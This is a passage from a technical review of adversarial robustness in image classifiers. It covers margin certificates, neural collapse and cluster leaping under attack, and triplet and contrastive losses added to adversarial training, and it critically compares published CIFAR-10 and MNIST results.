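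The certified distance can also be much smaller than the distance an attacker actually has to move. The two are equal only when the image lies on the straight line between its two neighbours. Suppose the right-class neighbour is 3 away, the wrong-class neighbour is 5 away, and the two are 4 apart. The half-margin is 1, but the attacker has to move 2 to reach the plane halfway between the neighbours. In general, for one pair of neighbours, the distance to that plane is the half-margin multiplied by (*d*₊ + *d*₋) and divided by the distance between the neighbours. This factor is close to 1 for an image very near its right-class neighbour, and can be much larger for an image in a widely spread class. The half-margin therefore favours tight clusters, because pulling a class together can raise it without moving the boundary by as much.

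In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) computed the exact smallest adversarial perturbations for a 1-nearest-neighbour search on raw MNIST pixels. They found that 52.1% of test images withstood every perturbation up to a norm of 1.5, whereas the half-margin certifies only 9.8% for the same kind of search. They then replaced the training images with 4,000 learned prototypes, placed to increase a close lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. This raised the share of test images shown to withstand such perturbations to 75.5% and slightly improved clean accuracy.

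Such exact calculations require the search distance and the attacker's limit to be measured in the same space. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein placed prototypes in the feature space of a fixed network, where distances roughly match how different two images look to people. The classifier got 80.3% of clean images right and had a certified accuracy of 40.5% against perturbations limited in that feature distance. When they limited the perturbation in pixels instead, so that the two distances were in different spaces, accuracy fell to 5% with an L2 limit of 0.5 and, in a separate test, to 0% with an L∞ limit of 8/255. A certificate in feature space therefore gives very little protection against pixel perturbations without a bound on how far they can move the features.

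### Ways to hold down the sensitivity

One way to bound *L* for an existing network is to average its features over random noise. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) runs many noisy copies of an image through the network and uses the mean of their features. For any network whose original feature vectors have length at most *F*, noise with standard deviation σ per pixel gives averaged features with an *L* of at most about 0.8*F*/σ.

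When *L* is controlled, more separation directly increases the perturbation that can be certified, but only up to a limit. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the margin cannot exceed 2, and by the sharper formula in *RetrievalGuard* even a margin of 2 would certify a perturbation of only about 1.35σ. More noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognise. In tests on photographs of products for sale, stronger noise let Wu, Zhang and Huang certify larger perturbations but lowered the share of images whose nearest neighbour was correct before any attack. The method is also slow, taking about three minutes per image with 100,000 noisy copies.

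In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) make one noisy copy of each training image and penalise the network if the features move more than a target *L* times as far as the pixels. They then freeze the network and learn one prototype image per class. The classifier picks the class whose prototype has the nearest features to those of the input image.

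On MNIST the penalty raised the mean norm of C&W perturbations from 1.57 to 2.93 and clean accuracy from 97.8% to 98.1%. On CIFAR-10 the norm stayed at 0.194, and clean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.5%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the norm rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which was within the variation between runs.

Khan and colleagues explain why a smaller *L* doesn't automatically mean a larger guarantee. A network that moves its features less also leaves the classes closer together, so *m* shrinks along with *L*. A network that gives every image the same features has *L* = 0 and no margin. The CIFAR-10 network's features moved further than its target *L* allowed for 95% of the noisy copies, compared with 25% on MNIST, so *m*/(2*L*) with the target *L* was not a valid certificate on either dataset. Random noise is also a weak test of sensitivity, since an attacker will look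 for the direction in which the features move most.

### Positive or negative α?

On MNIST, separating the classes with α = 1 made a neighbour vote more accurate but also easier to fool. This is at most weak support for Frosst and colleagues, who mix the classes with a negative α, because the two experiments have little in common.

| | Frosst and colleagues | Sitawarin and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| α | negative (classes mixed) | 1 (classes separated) |
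| Layers searched | every hidden layer | third convolutional layer |
| Target of the attack | the network's output | the neighbour vote |
| What they measured | how closely credibility follows accuracy | smallest perturbation that changes the vote |

The two results are compatible. Mixed features might make doubtful predictions easier to detect and still be easy for a neighbour-aware attacker to push across a narrow margin. Frosst and colleagues claim only the improvement in detection. The drop in robustness with α = 1 doesn't imply a gain with α = −1, because a negative α narrows the margin and the loss doesn't guarantee that the sensitivity falls by more.

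Sitawarin and Wagner provide one small piece of direct evidence. They tried several positive and negative values of α but reported results only for α = 1, because it was the best. They chose settings for robustness, provided that accuracy was comparable, so the mixed networks presumably did no better under the neighbour-aware attack. If so, the most robust value they found was still worse than leaving the loss out. This counts mildly against both signs of α, but without the missing figures we cannot tell how far the mixed networks fell short, or whether their robustness or their accuracy ruled them out.

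## Where attacked inputs land among the class clusters

A network trained long enough with cross-entropy alone can separate the classes more thoroughly than the networks in the MNIST comparison. The last-layer features of each class shrink almost to a point, and these points spread out evenly. Attacks on such a network show where an image's features go when the clusters are about as tight and well separated as they can be.

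### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this state neural collapse. They kept training networks after the training error reached zero, while the loss was still falling, and found the same pattern with three architectures and seven datasets.

We shift all features so that their average over the training set is zero. Let *h* be an image's features just before the logits, *μᵢ* the average features (the centre) of class *i*, *wᵢ* the weights that produce the logit of class *i*, and *C* the number of classes. Late in training, the network approaches four conditions.

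1. The spread within each class vanishes, so *h* = *μᵢ* for every training image of class *i*.
2. The centres all have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(*C* − 1).
3. The weights *wᵢ* point in the same direction as the centre *μᵢ*.
4. The network gives each image the label of the nearest class centre.

The second condition describes the arrangement that Pang and colleagues fixed in advance for their Max-Mahalanobis loss. For ten classes the angle is 96.38°.

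The fourth condition follows from the others. The squared distance from *h* to a centre is

‖*h* − *μᵢ*‖² = ‖*h*‖² − 2*h*·*μᵢ* + ‖*μᵢ*‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the centres have equal length. The nearest centre is therefore the one with the largest dot product *h*·*μᵢ*. The logit of class *i* is *wᵢ*·*h* plus a constant. If *wᵢ* is the same multiple of *μᵢ* for every class and the constants are equal, the largest logit belongs to the nearest centre.

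A collapsed network is already a nearest-centre classifier, so replacing its last layer with a neighbour vote would change very little. Papyan and colleagues listed better robustness among the benefits of collapse.

### From one class centre to another

Su, Zhang and colleagues tested that idea in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). They trained VGG and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, well past zero training error. The clean training images collapsed as expected.

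They first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each pixel value, which hardly changed the clusters. This noise typically has about the same L2 norm as the largest perturbation within the usual L∞ limit of 8/255.

Ten steps of PGD within that limit destroyed the pattern. Grouped by their true classes, the attacked images formed neither tight clusters nor evenly spread centres. But when Su and colleagues grouped them by the label the network now gave them, the average of each group lay in nearly the same direction as the clean centre of that class. The angles were small, on the order of 0.2 radians (11.4°), compared with 96.38° between two centres. They call this cluster leaping. (Mao and colleagues had made a similar observation in work that added a triplet loss to adversarial training.)

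This PGD attack only raises the loss for the correct label, so it isn't obvious that the features should end up near any other class. The gradient suggests why they do. For an image of class *i*, the cross-entropy rises fastest when the features move in the direction

sum over *j* ≠ *i* of *pⱼ*(*wⱼ* − *wᵢ*)

where *pⱼ* is the probability the network gives to class *j*. The most probable wrong class contributes most to the sum. Moving towards it makes it more probable still, which increases its share of the next step. Since the weights line up with the centres, the features tend to head for one wrong centre.

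The small angles are between averages. The images that the network labels "dog" after an attack may come from several classes, and traces of their original classes could cancel out in the average. Targeted attacks give clearer evidence because each group can be drawn from a single original class. Su and colleagues pushed every image of each class towards the next class in the list. Every attack succeeded, and the group averages again lined up with the clean centres of the target classes, but the averages varied in length and the individual images were more scattered than clean ones.

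That scatter would probably not stop a neighbour vote from choosing the wrong class. Suppose the clean centres have length 1, and an attacked image lies 11.4° from the direction of a wrong centre but half as far from the origin. It is then 0.52 from the wrong centre and at least 1.08 from every other. Since the training features sit at the centres, its nearest 75 neighbours, and even its nearest thousand, would all carry the wrong label. Su and colleagues did not run such a vote, but the geometry implies that an attacked image's neighbours can all agree on the wrong class. A detector that looks for disagreement among last-layer neighbours would not flag such an image.

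The failure occurs because the features are too sensitive to input changes in particular directions. Random noise of the same size as the attack barely moves them. Narrow margins cannot explain the failure, since the margins in a collapsed layer are about as wide as the scale of the features allows.

### Accuracy in the early layers

Su and colleagues also computed class centres at other layers and labelled each image by the nearest centre. In the early layers of ordinary networks, this method correctly classified about 40% of attacked training and test images, although the attack reduced the networks' own accuracy to about zero. Attacked images were as tightly clustered as clean ones in those layers. The method lost this accuracy in later layers.

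This does not show that the early layers resist an informed attacker, because the attack targeted the network's output and did not reward moving the early features towards the wrong centre. An attacker who knew about the early-layer classifier could follow gradients through the distances to its centres, which change smoothly with the pixels. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors had likewise looked robust on MNIST until Sitawarin and Wagner targeted it more carefully. The early layers of ordinary networks also scored higher than those of adversarially trained ones, but Su and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable.

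*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same effect as a defence. The system measures how similar an image's features are to the class centres at several layers, and flags the image if even the best match is poor. The network labels unflagged images as usual. For flagged images, three middle layers each vote for the class with the nearest centre. The attack on CIFAR-10 was 20 steps of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

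| | ResNet-20, clean | ResNet-20, attacked | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.03% | 4.91% | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| Class centres in middle layers | 82.77% | 44.17% | 80.01% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% | 78.48% | 50.74% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that researchers had overlooked. The table doesn't support this, because the attack on the middle-layer system ignored both the centres and the vote. Sun and colleagues also picked the middle layers by their accuracy on attacked images and used both clean and attacked images to set the threshold for flagging, so the system was tuned to the attack it faced.

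The ResNet-20's features had collapsed into tight clusters in several late layers, while the ResNet-18's showed no marked clustering. The ResNet-18 still scored slightly higher under attack, so tight clusters were evidently not the source of the accuracy.

### Robust networks with and without collapse

Adversarial training changes where attacked images land. Su and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples until they labelled every attacked training image correctly. Both the clean and attacked images then collapsed, and the angle between each class's clean and attacked centres shrank to almost zero, so attacked training images stayed with their own class. The attacked images were still somewhat more spread out than the clean ones. Collapse also built up more slowly from layer to layer than in ordinary networks, which fits the high neighbour loss that Frosst and colleagues measured in the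 early layers of a PGD-trained network.

But a network can be robust without collapsing. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the network's predictions for a clean image and for its attacked copy. In the form that Su and colleagues used, the loss is

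cross-entropy(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *β* × KL(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x̃*))

where *f*(*x*) is the set of class probabilities for the clean image, *f*(*x̃*) is the set for the attacked copy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy under white-box attack, when the earlier defences they compared with had reached at most about 47%.

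Su and colleagues set *β* to 6 and trained until both parts of the loss were close to zero. By their measures, the features were still about ten times further from collapse than after adversarial training, and the angles between the centres did not approach equality. Results on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette were similar. Collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness. It is not sufficient either, because the ordinary networks collapsed and then failed under attack.

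Complete collapse may even discard useful information, because it places the centre for cars no nearer to trucks than to frogs, although cars and trucks both have wheels. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much adversarially trained networks rely on such shared features. For each class, they averaged each last-layer feature's contribution to that class's logit on attacked test images, then compared these averages between classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108. Sharing between classes rose until then and fell afterwards, while robust accuracy on the training images kept improving.

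Their explanation is that wheels raise the logits for both "car" and "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, even though wheels still help to rule out the other eight classes in a new image. When the network learned from the softer labels of a second network, it kept more of the shared features and lost less robustness late in training. This somewhat supports Frosst and colleagues' case for features that several classes share. The evidence is mostly correlational, though, and Wei and colleagues note that the network also memorises its training images in the later epochs.

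Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far attacks move the features in small MNIST networks. They divided the average movement by the typical distance between two clean images. They trained one group of networks on FGSM examples and another on examples from a weaker single-step attack, which changes only the most influential pixel by the full amount and the rest by less. The table shows the results under FGSM at the largest perturbation tested.

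| Training | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Relative movement of features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| On the weaker attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| On FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues emphasise that ranking defences by accuracy and by feature geometry can give opposite orders. But they measured each network's accuracy under the attack it had trained on, and the movement of its features under all the attacks. The attacks differ in strength. With the same nominal limit, an ordinary network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and only 5.5 under the weaker attack. When all the networks face the same attack, as in the table, the two rankings agree. The networks were very small and trained on only 1,000 images, and the distances were measured in a three-dimensional map of the features instead of between the features themselves.

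Some recent defences still try to improve robustness by rearranging the classes, though they use different arrangements. *3D-ANC* (2025) spreads the class centres at equal angles to protect networks that recognise three-dimensional shapes. *CCAR* (2026) replaces the equal angles with a block structure and argues that regions of the feature space with almost no activity can absorb perturbations. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) trains layer by layer for compact, well-separated classes and reports robustness to white-box and black-box attacks.

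The leaps between clusters are a reason for caution about all three, because ordinary networks already have compact classes at equal angles on their training images and still fail on attacked inputs. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) addresses the narrower case of datasets in which some classes are rare. It adds a penalty to adversarial training that pushes the last layer's weights towards equal angles. Training on such data makes the angles unequal, so there is a distortion for the penalty to correct.

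### Collapse on new images

A neighbour classifier has to label new images, which cluster less tightly than the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, for several architectures on five image datasets. This ratio often fell close to zero on the training images but stayed well above zero on the test images in every case.

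They also argue that full collapse on new images is impossible in practice. If every new image landed on the centre of its correct class regardless of the training set's size, a network trained on ten images would classify as well as any classifier could. Test images did cluster more tightly as the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images.

In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) prove that if two classes have collapsed on the training images, their relative spread on new images is small too, up to an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training images per class. This result is compatible with that of Hui and colleagues, despite seeming to contradict it, because it concerns a growing training set, whereas Hui and colleagues study continued training on a fixed one. In an AIhub interview about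 a follow-up paper on neural collapse, *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers say they do see collapse on test data, but at a much slower rate.

Looser clusters help an attacker. A new image's features often start some way from their class centre, and if they lie towards another class, the attacker has less far to move them. Su and colleagues found that test images were even further from collapse after adversarial training or TRADES than after ordinary training. Their robust networks labelled fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, so the matching clusters of clean and attacked training images largely failed to carry over to test images, which are the ones a neighbour classifier would have to label.

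## Combining neighbour losses with adversarial training

The losses described so far arrange the features of clean images, but an attack can move an image's features out of that arrangement. Several methods therefore combine adversarial training with a neighbour or contrastive loss, which they compute on the features of images attacked during training. The loss then depends on where the attack moves those features, so it acts on both the margin and the sensitivity.

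The two networks from the earlier example give a pair of images, 2 apart in pixels, the features 0 and 20. The feature rises evenly between the images in one network and jumps from 0 to 20 close to the first image in the other, but a loss on clean features is the same for both. If an attacker moves the first image by 0.2, its feature becomes 2 in the even network and 20 in the other. If a clean image of the same class has the feature 0, the squared distances from the attacked image to that image and to the wrong-class image are 4 and 324 in the even network, and 400 and 0 in the other. With a gap of 1, the triplet loss is 0 in the even network and 401 in the other.

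Training on attacked features directly encourages them to stay nearer to the right class than to any other, without requiring a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. But it doesn't guarantee that they will, because the training attack may miss the worst perturbation and each batch contains only a few of the stored neighbours.

### Triplets with an attacked anchor

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, built this idea around the triplet loss. Their training repeats four steps.

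1. Attack a clean image with PGD on the cross-entropy, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Use the attacked image as the anchor, and pick a random clean image of its true class as the positive.
3. Draw a sample of clean images, 500 on CIFAR-10, and use the wrong-class image whose features lie nearest to the anchor's as the negative.
4. Update the network to reduce a weighted sum of three terms.

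The sum for one triplet is

cross-entropy(*x*′, *y*) + λ₁ × max(0, *D*(*z*′, *zₚ*) − *D*(*z*′, *zₙ*) + *m*) + λ₂ × (‖*z*′‖ + ‖*zₚ*‖ + ‖*zₙ*‖)

Here *x*′ is the attacked image, *z*′ is its feature vector in the layer before the logits, and *zₚ* and *zₙ* are the feature vectors of the positive and the negative. The distance *D* is one minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity. The last term keeps the feature vectors short. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues set λ₁ to 2, λ₂ to 0.001 and the gap *m* to 0.03, and added a second triplet with another positive.

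Suppose an attacked image has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with another image of its class. If its similarity to the nearest wrong-class image is 0.80, the triplet term is zero. If that similarity is 0.88, the term is 0.10 − 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.01, and training pushes the attacked image and the wrong-class image further apart.

To save computation, Mao and colleagues leave the triplet term out of the attack in the first step and attack only one image per triplet. The network therefore learns to keep an image's neighbours in feature space the same under attacks on the network's output, which may be easier than doing so under attacks designed to change those neighbours.

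### What the triplet loss added

Mao and colleagues compared their method with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also trained two variants of their method. The first used a random wrong-class image as the negative, and the second used the clean image as the anchor and the attacked image as the positive. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD, run either once or from 20 random starting points. With 20 starting points, an image counts as correct only if every run fails.

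| Training | Clean | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| With triplets, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| With triplets, clean anchor | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |
| With triplets, full method | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

The full method gained 4.8 percentage points under the stronger attack. Nearly all of this came from the choice of negative, since random negatives gained only 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by six points. Most random wrong-class images already lie far from the anchor and contribute no gradient. Using the attacked image as the anchor instead of the positive, which puts it in both distances rather than one, mattered much less.

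If Mao and colleagues had attacked from a single starting point, the random-negative network would have looked nearly as good as the others. With more starting points, it lost 4.4 points of accuracy, while the other networks lost at most 1.6. The larger drop suggests that the random-negative network's training made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find without removing them.

Mao and colleagues report the best results when the negative is chosen from 500 to 1,000 candidate images, but differences of about a point may be noise. Accuracy under PGD varied only from 50.20% to 51.22% between 250 and 2,000 candidates. The network with 500 candidates in this comparison scored 50.46%, while the main network, which apparently used the same number, scored 51.59%. Searching more candidates also slowed training. A step took 6.0 seconds with 2,000 candidates, compared with 1.8 seconds for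 one random negative.

Other measurements confirm that the triplet loss changed where attacks move an image's features. Mao and colleagues divided the average distance between attacked images and clean images of their true class by the average distance among those clean images. A ratio of 1 would mean that attacked images lie no further out than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the ratio from 3.60 for an ordinary network to 1.34, and adding the triplet loss lowered it to 1.19.

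The gain was smaller in other settings. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 34.83% to 35.38%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it rose from 19.25% to 20.47% under the attack with 20 starts, while clean accuracy fell from 44.77% to 40.89%.

Croce and Hein later tested the CIFAR-10 triplet model with AutoAttack and measured 47.41% accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. So 3.4 points of the gain remained, whereas the Max-Mahalanobis and prototype losses failed completely without adversarial training. The triplet network was ahead under each of AutoAttack's four attacks, by 3.2 to 4.9 points. Its lead was largest under PGD with cross-entropy, the kind of attack it had trained on. The black-box attack was the weakest of the four against it, so the network doesn't show the symptom of gradient masking in which black-box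 attacks beat gradient-based ones.

This is the best evidence that a neighbour loss can improve robustness, but the effect is small compared with other changes to adversarial training. In the same tests, a network from Rice and colleagues (2020) kept 53.42%. They used no loss on the features and stopped training before the network overfitted. Their network was larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping, but it does show that a three-point gain over one baseline may disappear against a better one.

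### Contrastive losses on attacked images

The triplet loss compares an attacked image with one or two images of the same class and one image of another class, while the supervised contrastive loss can compare it with a whole batch. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed a supervised contrastive method in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* and compared it with the adversarial supervised contrastive learning of Bui and colleagues (2021).

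As Park and colleagues describe the earlier method, the attack maximises cross-entropy, and the network then minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image together with a supervised contrastive loss. As in the method of Mao and colleagues, the contrastive loss does not influence the attack.

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this objective and got 41.42% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Plain adversarial training got 49.18% in their experiments, so the contrastive loss made the network less robust. This is weak evidence against the original method, because they tested a simplified version, trained from scratch for 100 epochs.

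Adversarial feature alignment changes both the pairs and the attack. It compares each attacked image only with the clean images in the batch, treating those of the same class as positives and the rest as negatives. The attack maximises this same contrastive loss, so it pushes the features away from the true class and towards the others, which is close to what a neighbour-aware attacker would do. Training minimises the loss on the attacked images, with a weight of 2, plus an ordinary supervised contrastive loss on clean images, with a weight of 1. Park and colleagues then freeze the features and train a linear output layer on adversarial examples.

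They justify the method with a simple theorem about nearest neighbours. If any two images of the same class lie closer together than any two images of different classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors. To see how close real features come to meeting this condition, they measured the smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class. In a network trained with the supervised contrastive loss only on clean images, this distance was 3.55 for clean test images but 1.45 after a PGD attack. With adversarial feature alignment, it was 3.67 for clean images and 3.26 after the attack.

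These figures support applying the loss to attacked images, since the separation of clean features largely vanished under attack when training used only clean images. But the theorem's condition was still far from being met. Even with feature alignment, the largest distance within a class was 19.0 under attack, about six times the smallest distance between classes.

Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, look impressive at first:

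| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, clean images only | 93.44% | 17.90% | 0.02% |
| Adversarial training | 83.77% | 49.18% | 38.15% |
| TRADES, *β* = 6 | 80.84% | 51.23% | 40.03% |
| AdvCL | 80.24% | 53.93% | 41.08% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 80.40% | 54.71% | 49.57% |
| Adversarial feature alignment | 91.01% | 57.77% | 52.05% |

AdvCL is a self-supervised contrastive method with adversarial training. Adversarial weight perturbation also trains the network against small harmful changes to its own weights.

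The apparent gain over adversarial training is 13.9 points under AutoAttack, but the baseline is suspiciously low. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% for a network of similar size that Wong and colleagues (2020) had trained with single-step attacks, which need little compute. The gain over adversarial weight perturbation, a fairer comparison, is 2.5 points.

Two details are further reasons for caution. Park and colleagues write that their network's accuracy improved slightly as PGD took more steps, although a longer attack should never do worse than a shorter one. They also tried an attack that maximises their own contrastive loss, and it fooled the network on only 28.99% of images, compared with 42.23% for ordinary PGD. This mainly shows that their adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one, though they take it as a sign of robustness to adaptive attackers. An attack on the features is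 also better suited to a neighbour vote than to the linear layer they tested.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues added their contrastive loss to a much stronger baseline. This baseline, from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), had greatly improved TRADES by adding images generated by a diffusion model. Both versions used a larger network, a million generated images, and the same batch size and number of epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.94% with the contrastive loss and 63.07% without it. Clean accuracy was 91.79% with it and 90.91% without it. With this baseline, the contrastive loss may have helped on clean images but did not measurably improve robustness.

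Labels seem to help when a contrastive loss does have an effect. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compared contrastive, supervised contrastive and standard supervised training, and reported that including labels in the contrastive loss improved robustness. Park and colleagues give a plausible reason. An attack on a self-supervised loss may push an image towards other images of its own class, because the loss treats them as negatives. These changes are wasted because they would not cause a classification error.

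### Image retrieval and C-LEAD

Some systems use the distances between features directly, for example to find photographs of the same species of bird. Ke (2025) studied attacks on such systems in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*. The training loss compares each image with learned representatives of the classes, called proxies. The attack moves an image's features as far as possible from those of its clean version, rather than towards a particular neighbour from the wrong class. Training then applies the proxy loss to the attacked image.

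Ke trained several networks together, each on a different part of the training data. Each attack targeted all the networks at once, and the final system takes a vote among them. On CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, Ke measured how often an image's nearest match belonged to the right species under ten-step PGD at 8/255. This happened 7.16% of the time without a defence, 17.98% with one adversarially trained network and 24.02% with the full system. On clean images, the full system scored 52.78% and the single adversarially trained network 53.24%.

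Both systems used the same neighbour loss, so the extra six points don't come from a better one. In a separate comparison, a vote among three independently trained networks scored 17.91%. Attacking the networks jointly raised this to 21.46%, and giving them different training data raised it to 24.02%. Ke chose a vote over an average partly because an average is differentiable and might help an attacker. Voting can mask gradients, and ten-step PGD is a weak test for such masking. But Ke found that each network in the group was more robust on its own than the alternatives, so masking by the vote cannot explain the whole gain.

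Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, returned to CIFAR-10 with a self-supervised contrastive loss. For each original image, the positives are two attacked versions, one made with PGD and the other with C&W. The negatives come from other images, whatever their class. Both attacks are standard, so neither maximises the contrastive loss. Ghosh and colleagues then froze the features and trained a linear layer to classify the images.

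Their ResNet-50 reached 68.67% accuracy under PGD at a limit of about 8/255, but the tests are too weak to support a claim of robustness. The same network scored only 55.28% under FGSM, a weaker attack, and their ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also scored lower under FGSM than under PGD. Their PGD also left an undefended ResNet-50 with 15.59% accuracy, whereas Mao and colleagues and Park and colleagues both reduced ordinary networks to 0% at this limit.

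Ghosh and colleagues compare their result with published figures for adversarial training, mostly on other architectures. They list TRADES on a ResNet-50 at 63.87% under PGD, nearly five points below their own result. Their PGD attack was probably too weak and they report no AutoAttack result, so the comparison cannot establish a gain.

### Adversarial training in 2026

Mao and colleagues started from a kind of plain adversarial training that is no longer a demanding baseline. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's analysis, which covers only models published up to 2024, has a far higher robust accuracy of 75.28%. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the best model reached 59.53% and was trained with additional data.

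The triplet network's 47.41% and the 52.05% from feature alignment are far below the present best, but they used smaller networks or less data, so their losses may still be useful. A neighbour loss now has to improve on a strong version of adversarial training, and a gain over a weak version is little evidence that it can. The experiment with generated images came closest to testing this, and robustness did not improve.

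More recent work still builds on adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, adds a module to a late layer of the network. The paper tests the module together with adversarial training, TRADES and the related method MART, and compares it with seven other modifications that also work alongside them. This design is more informative than comparing a new loss with an undefended network, because it shows what the addition contributes.

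### Neighbour votes on adversarially trained features

Adversarial training can also help a neighbour vote without any special loss on the features. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner adversarially trained some of their MNIST networks and then took the same neighbour vote. Training against L2 attacks raised the mean perturbation norm from 2.11 to 3.04 and lowered clean accuracy from 98.70% to 97.26%. None of the adversarially trained networks used the soft nearest-neighbour loss, so the experiment doesn't show how that loss and adversarial training would work together.

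Adversarial training made the features much less sensitive, reducing the Jacobian norm from 26.24 to 1.76. The local intrinsic dimension also fell, from 8.51 to 6.47. The soft nearest-neighbour loss had also lowered the dimension, but made the features more sensitive. If the perturbation norm is again roughly proportional to the margin divided by the Jacobian norm, adversarial training must have shrunk the margin to about a tenth of its previous size. Some of that decrease may only reflect smaller features. Either way, the features became more robust because their sensitivity fell by more than their margins did.

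Sitawarin and Wagner suggested why a neighbour vote on an adversarially trained network's features might do better than the network's own output. Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its output abruptly, so the network has trouble separating similar images from different classes. A neighbour vote can change abruptly even when the features change slowly. On MNIST, the vote raised clean accuracy from 94.70% for the adversarially trained network alone to 97.26%, and the perturbation norm rose slightly, from 2.91 to 3.04.

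They also found early evidence that gradient-based attacks can overstate the robustness of such systems. A vote on features trained against L∞ attacks at first seemed extremely robust to their gradient-based attack, but a slower attack that uses only the predicted labels found perturbations with a mean norm of about 2.0 on the first hundred test images. On the autoencoder and the network trained against L2 attacks, the gradient-based attack did at least as well as the slower one.

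On CIFAR-10 the vote seemed to give a much larger benefit. Sitawarin and Wagner used a 20-layer ResNet, trained either in the ordinary way or on L2 attacks:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbation norm | Accuracy at norm 0.5 | Accuracy at norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.99% | 0.21 | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary features with vote | 93.01% | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 80.45% | 1.24 | 68.5% | 49.2% |
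| Adversarially trained features with vote | 79.45% | 2.30 | 74.5% | 63.7% |

The neighbour vote made the ordinary network easier to fool, so a neighbour search does not add robustness by itself. With adversarially trained features, the vote nearly doubled the perturbation norm, from 1.24 to 2.30. But Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the networks with C&W and the votes with their own gradient-based attack, so the two figures differ in the attack used as well as the classifier.

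### The 2020 re-test

Sitawarin and Wagner used their stronger attack from 2020 to re-test several neighbour classifiers on MNIST. They tested a nearest-neighbour vote in the last convolutional layer, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, and a scheme from Dubey and colleagues (2019) that combines features from several layers and averages the class scores of the nearest neighbours. For each classifier, they attacked the first 100 test images it labelled correctly. The table gives the mean perturbation norms.

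| Neighbour method | Ordinary features, new attack | Adversarially trained features, old attack | Adversarially trained features, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in one layer | 1.52 | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 1.75 | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Dubey and colleagues' scheme | 1.26 | 2.70 | 2.40 |

The adversarially trained network alone had a norm of 2.83 under C&W. Under the new attack, the single-layer vote was clearly less robust than this. It had looked slightly more robust only because the old attack was weak. The old attack had also failed to find any adversarial example for 3% of the images.

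All three methods still did better with adversarially trained features, by 0.7 to 1.1. The single-layer vote also correctly labelled 98.71% of clean images, compared with 96.47% for the network alone. On MNIST, adding the vote improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness somewhat, so the earlier finding that it improved both did not hold.

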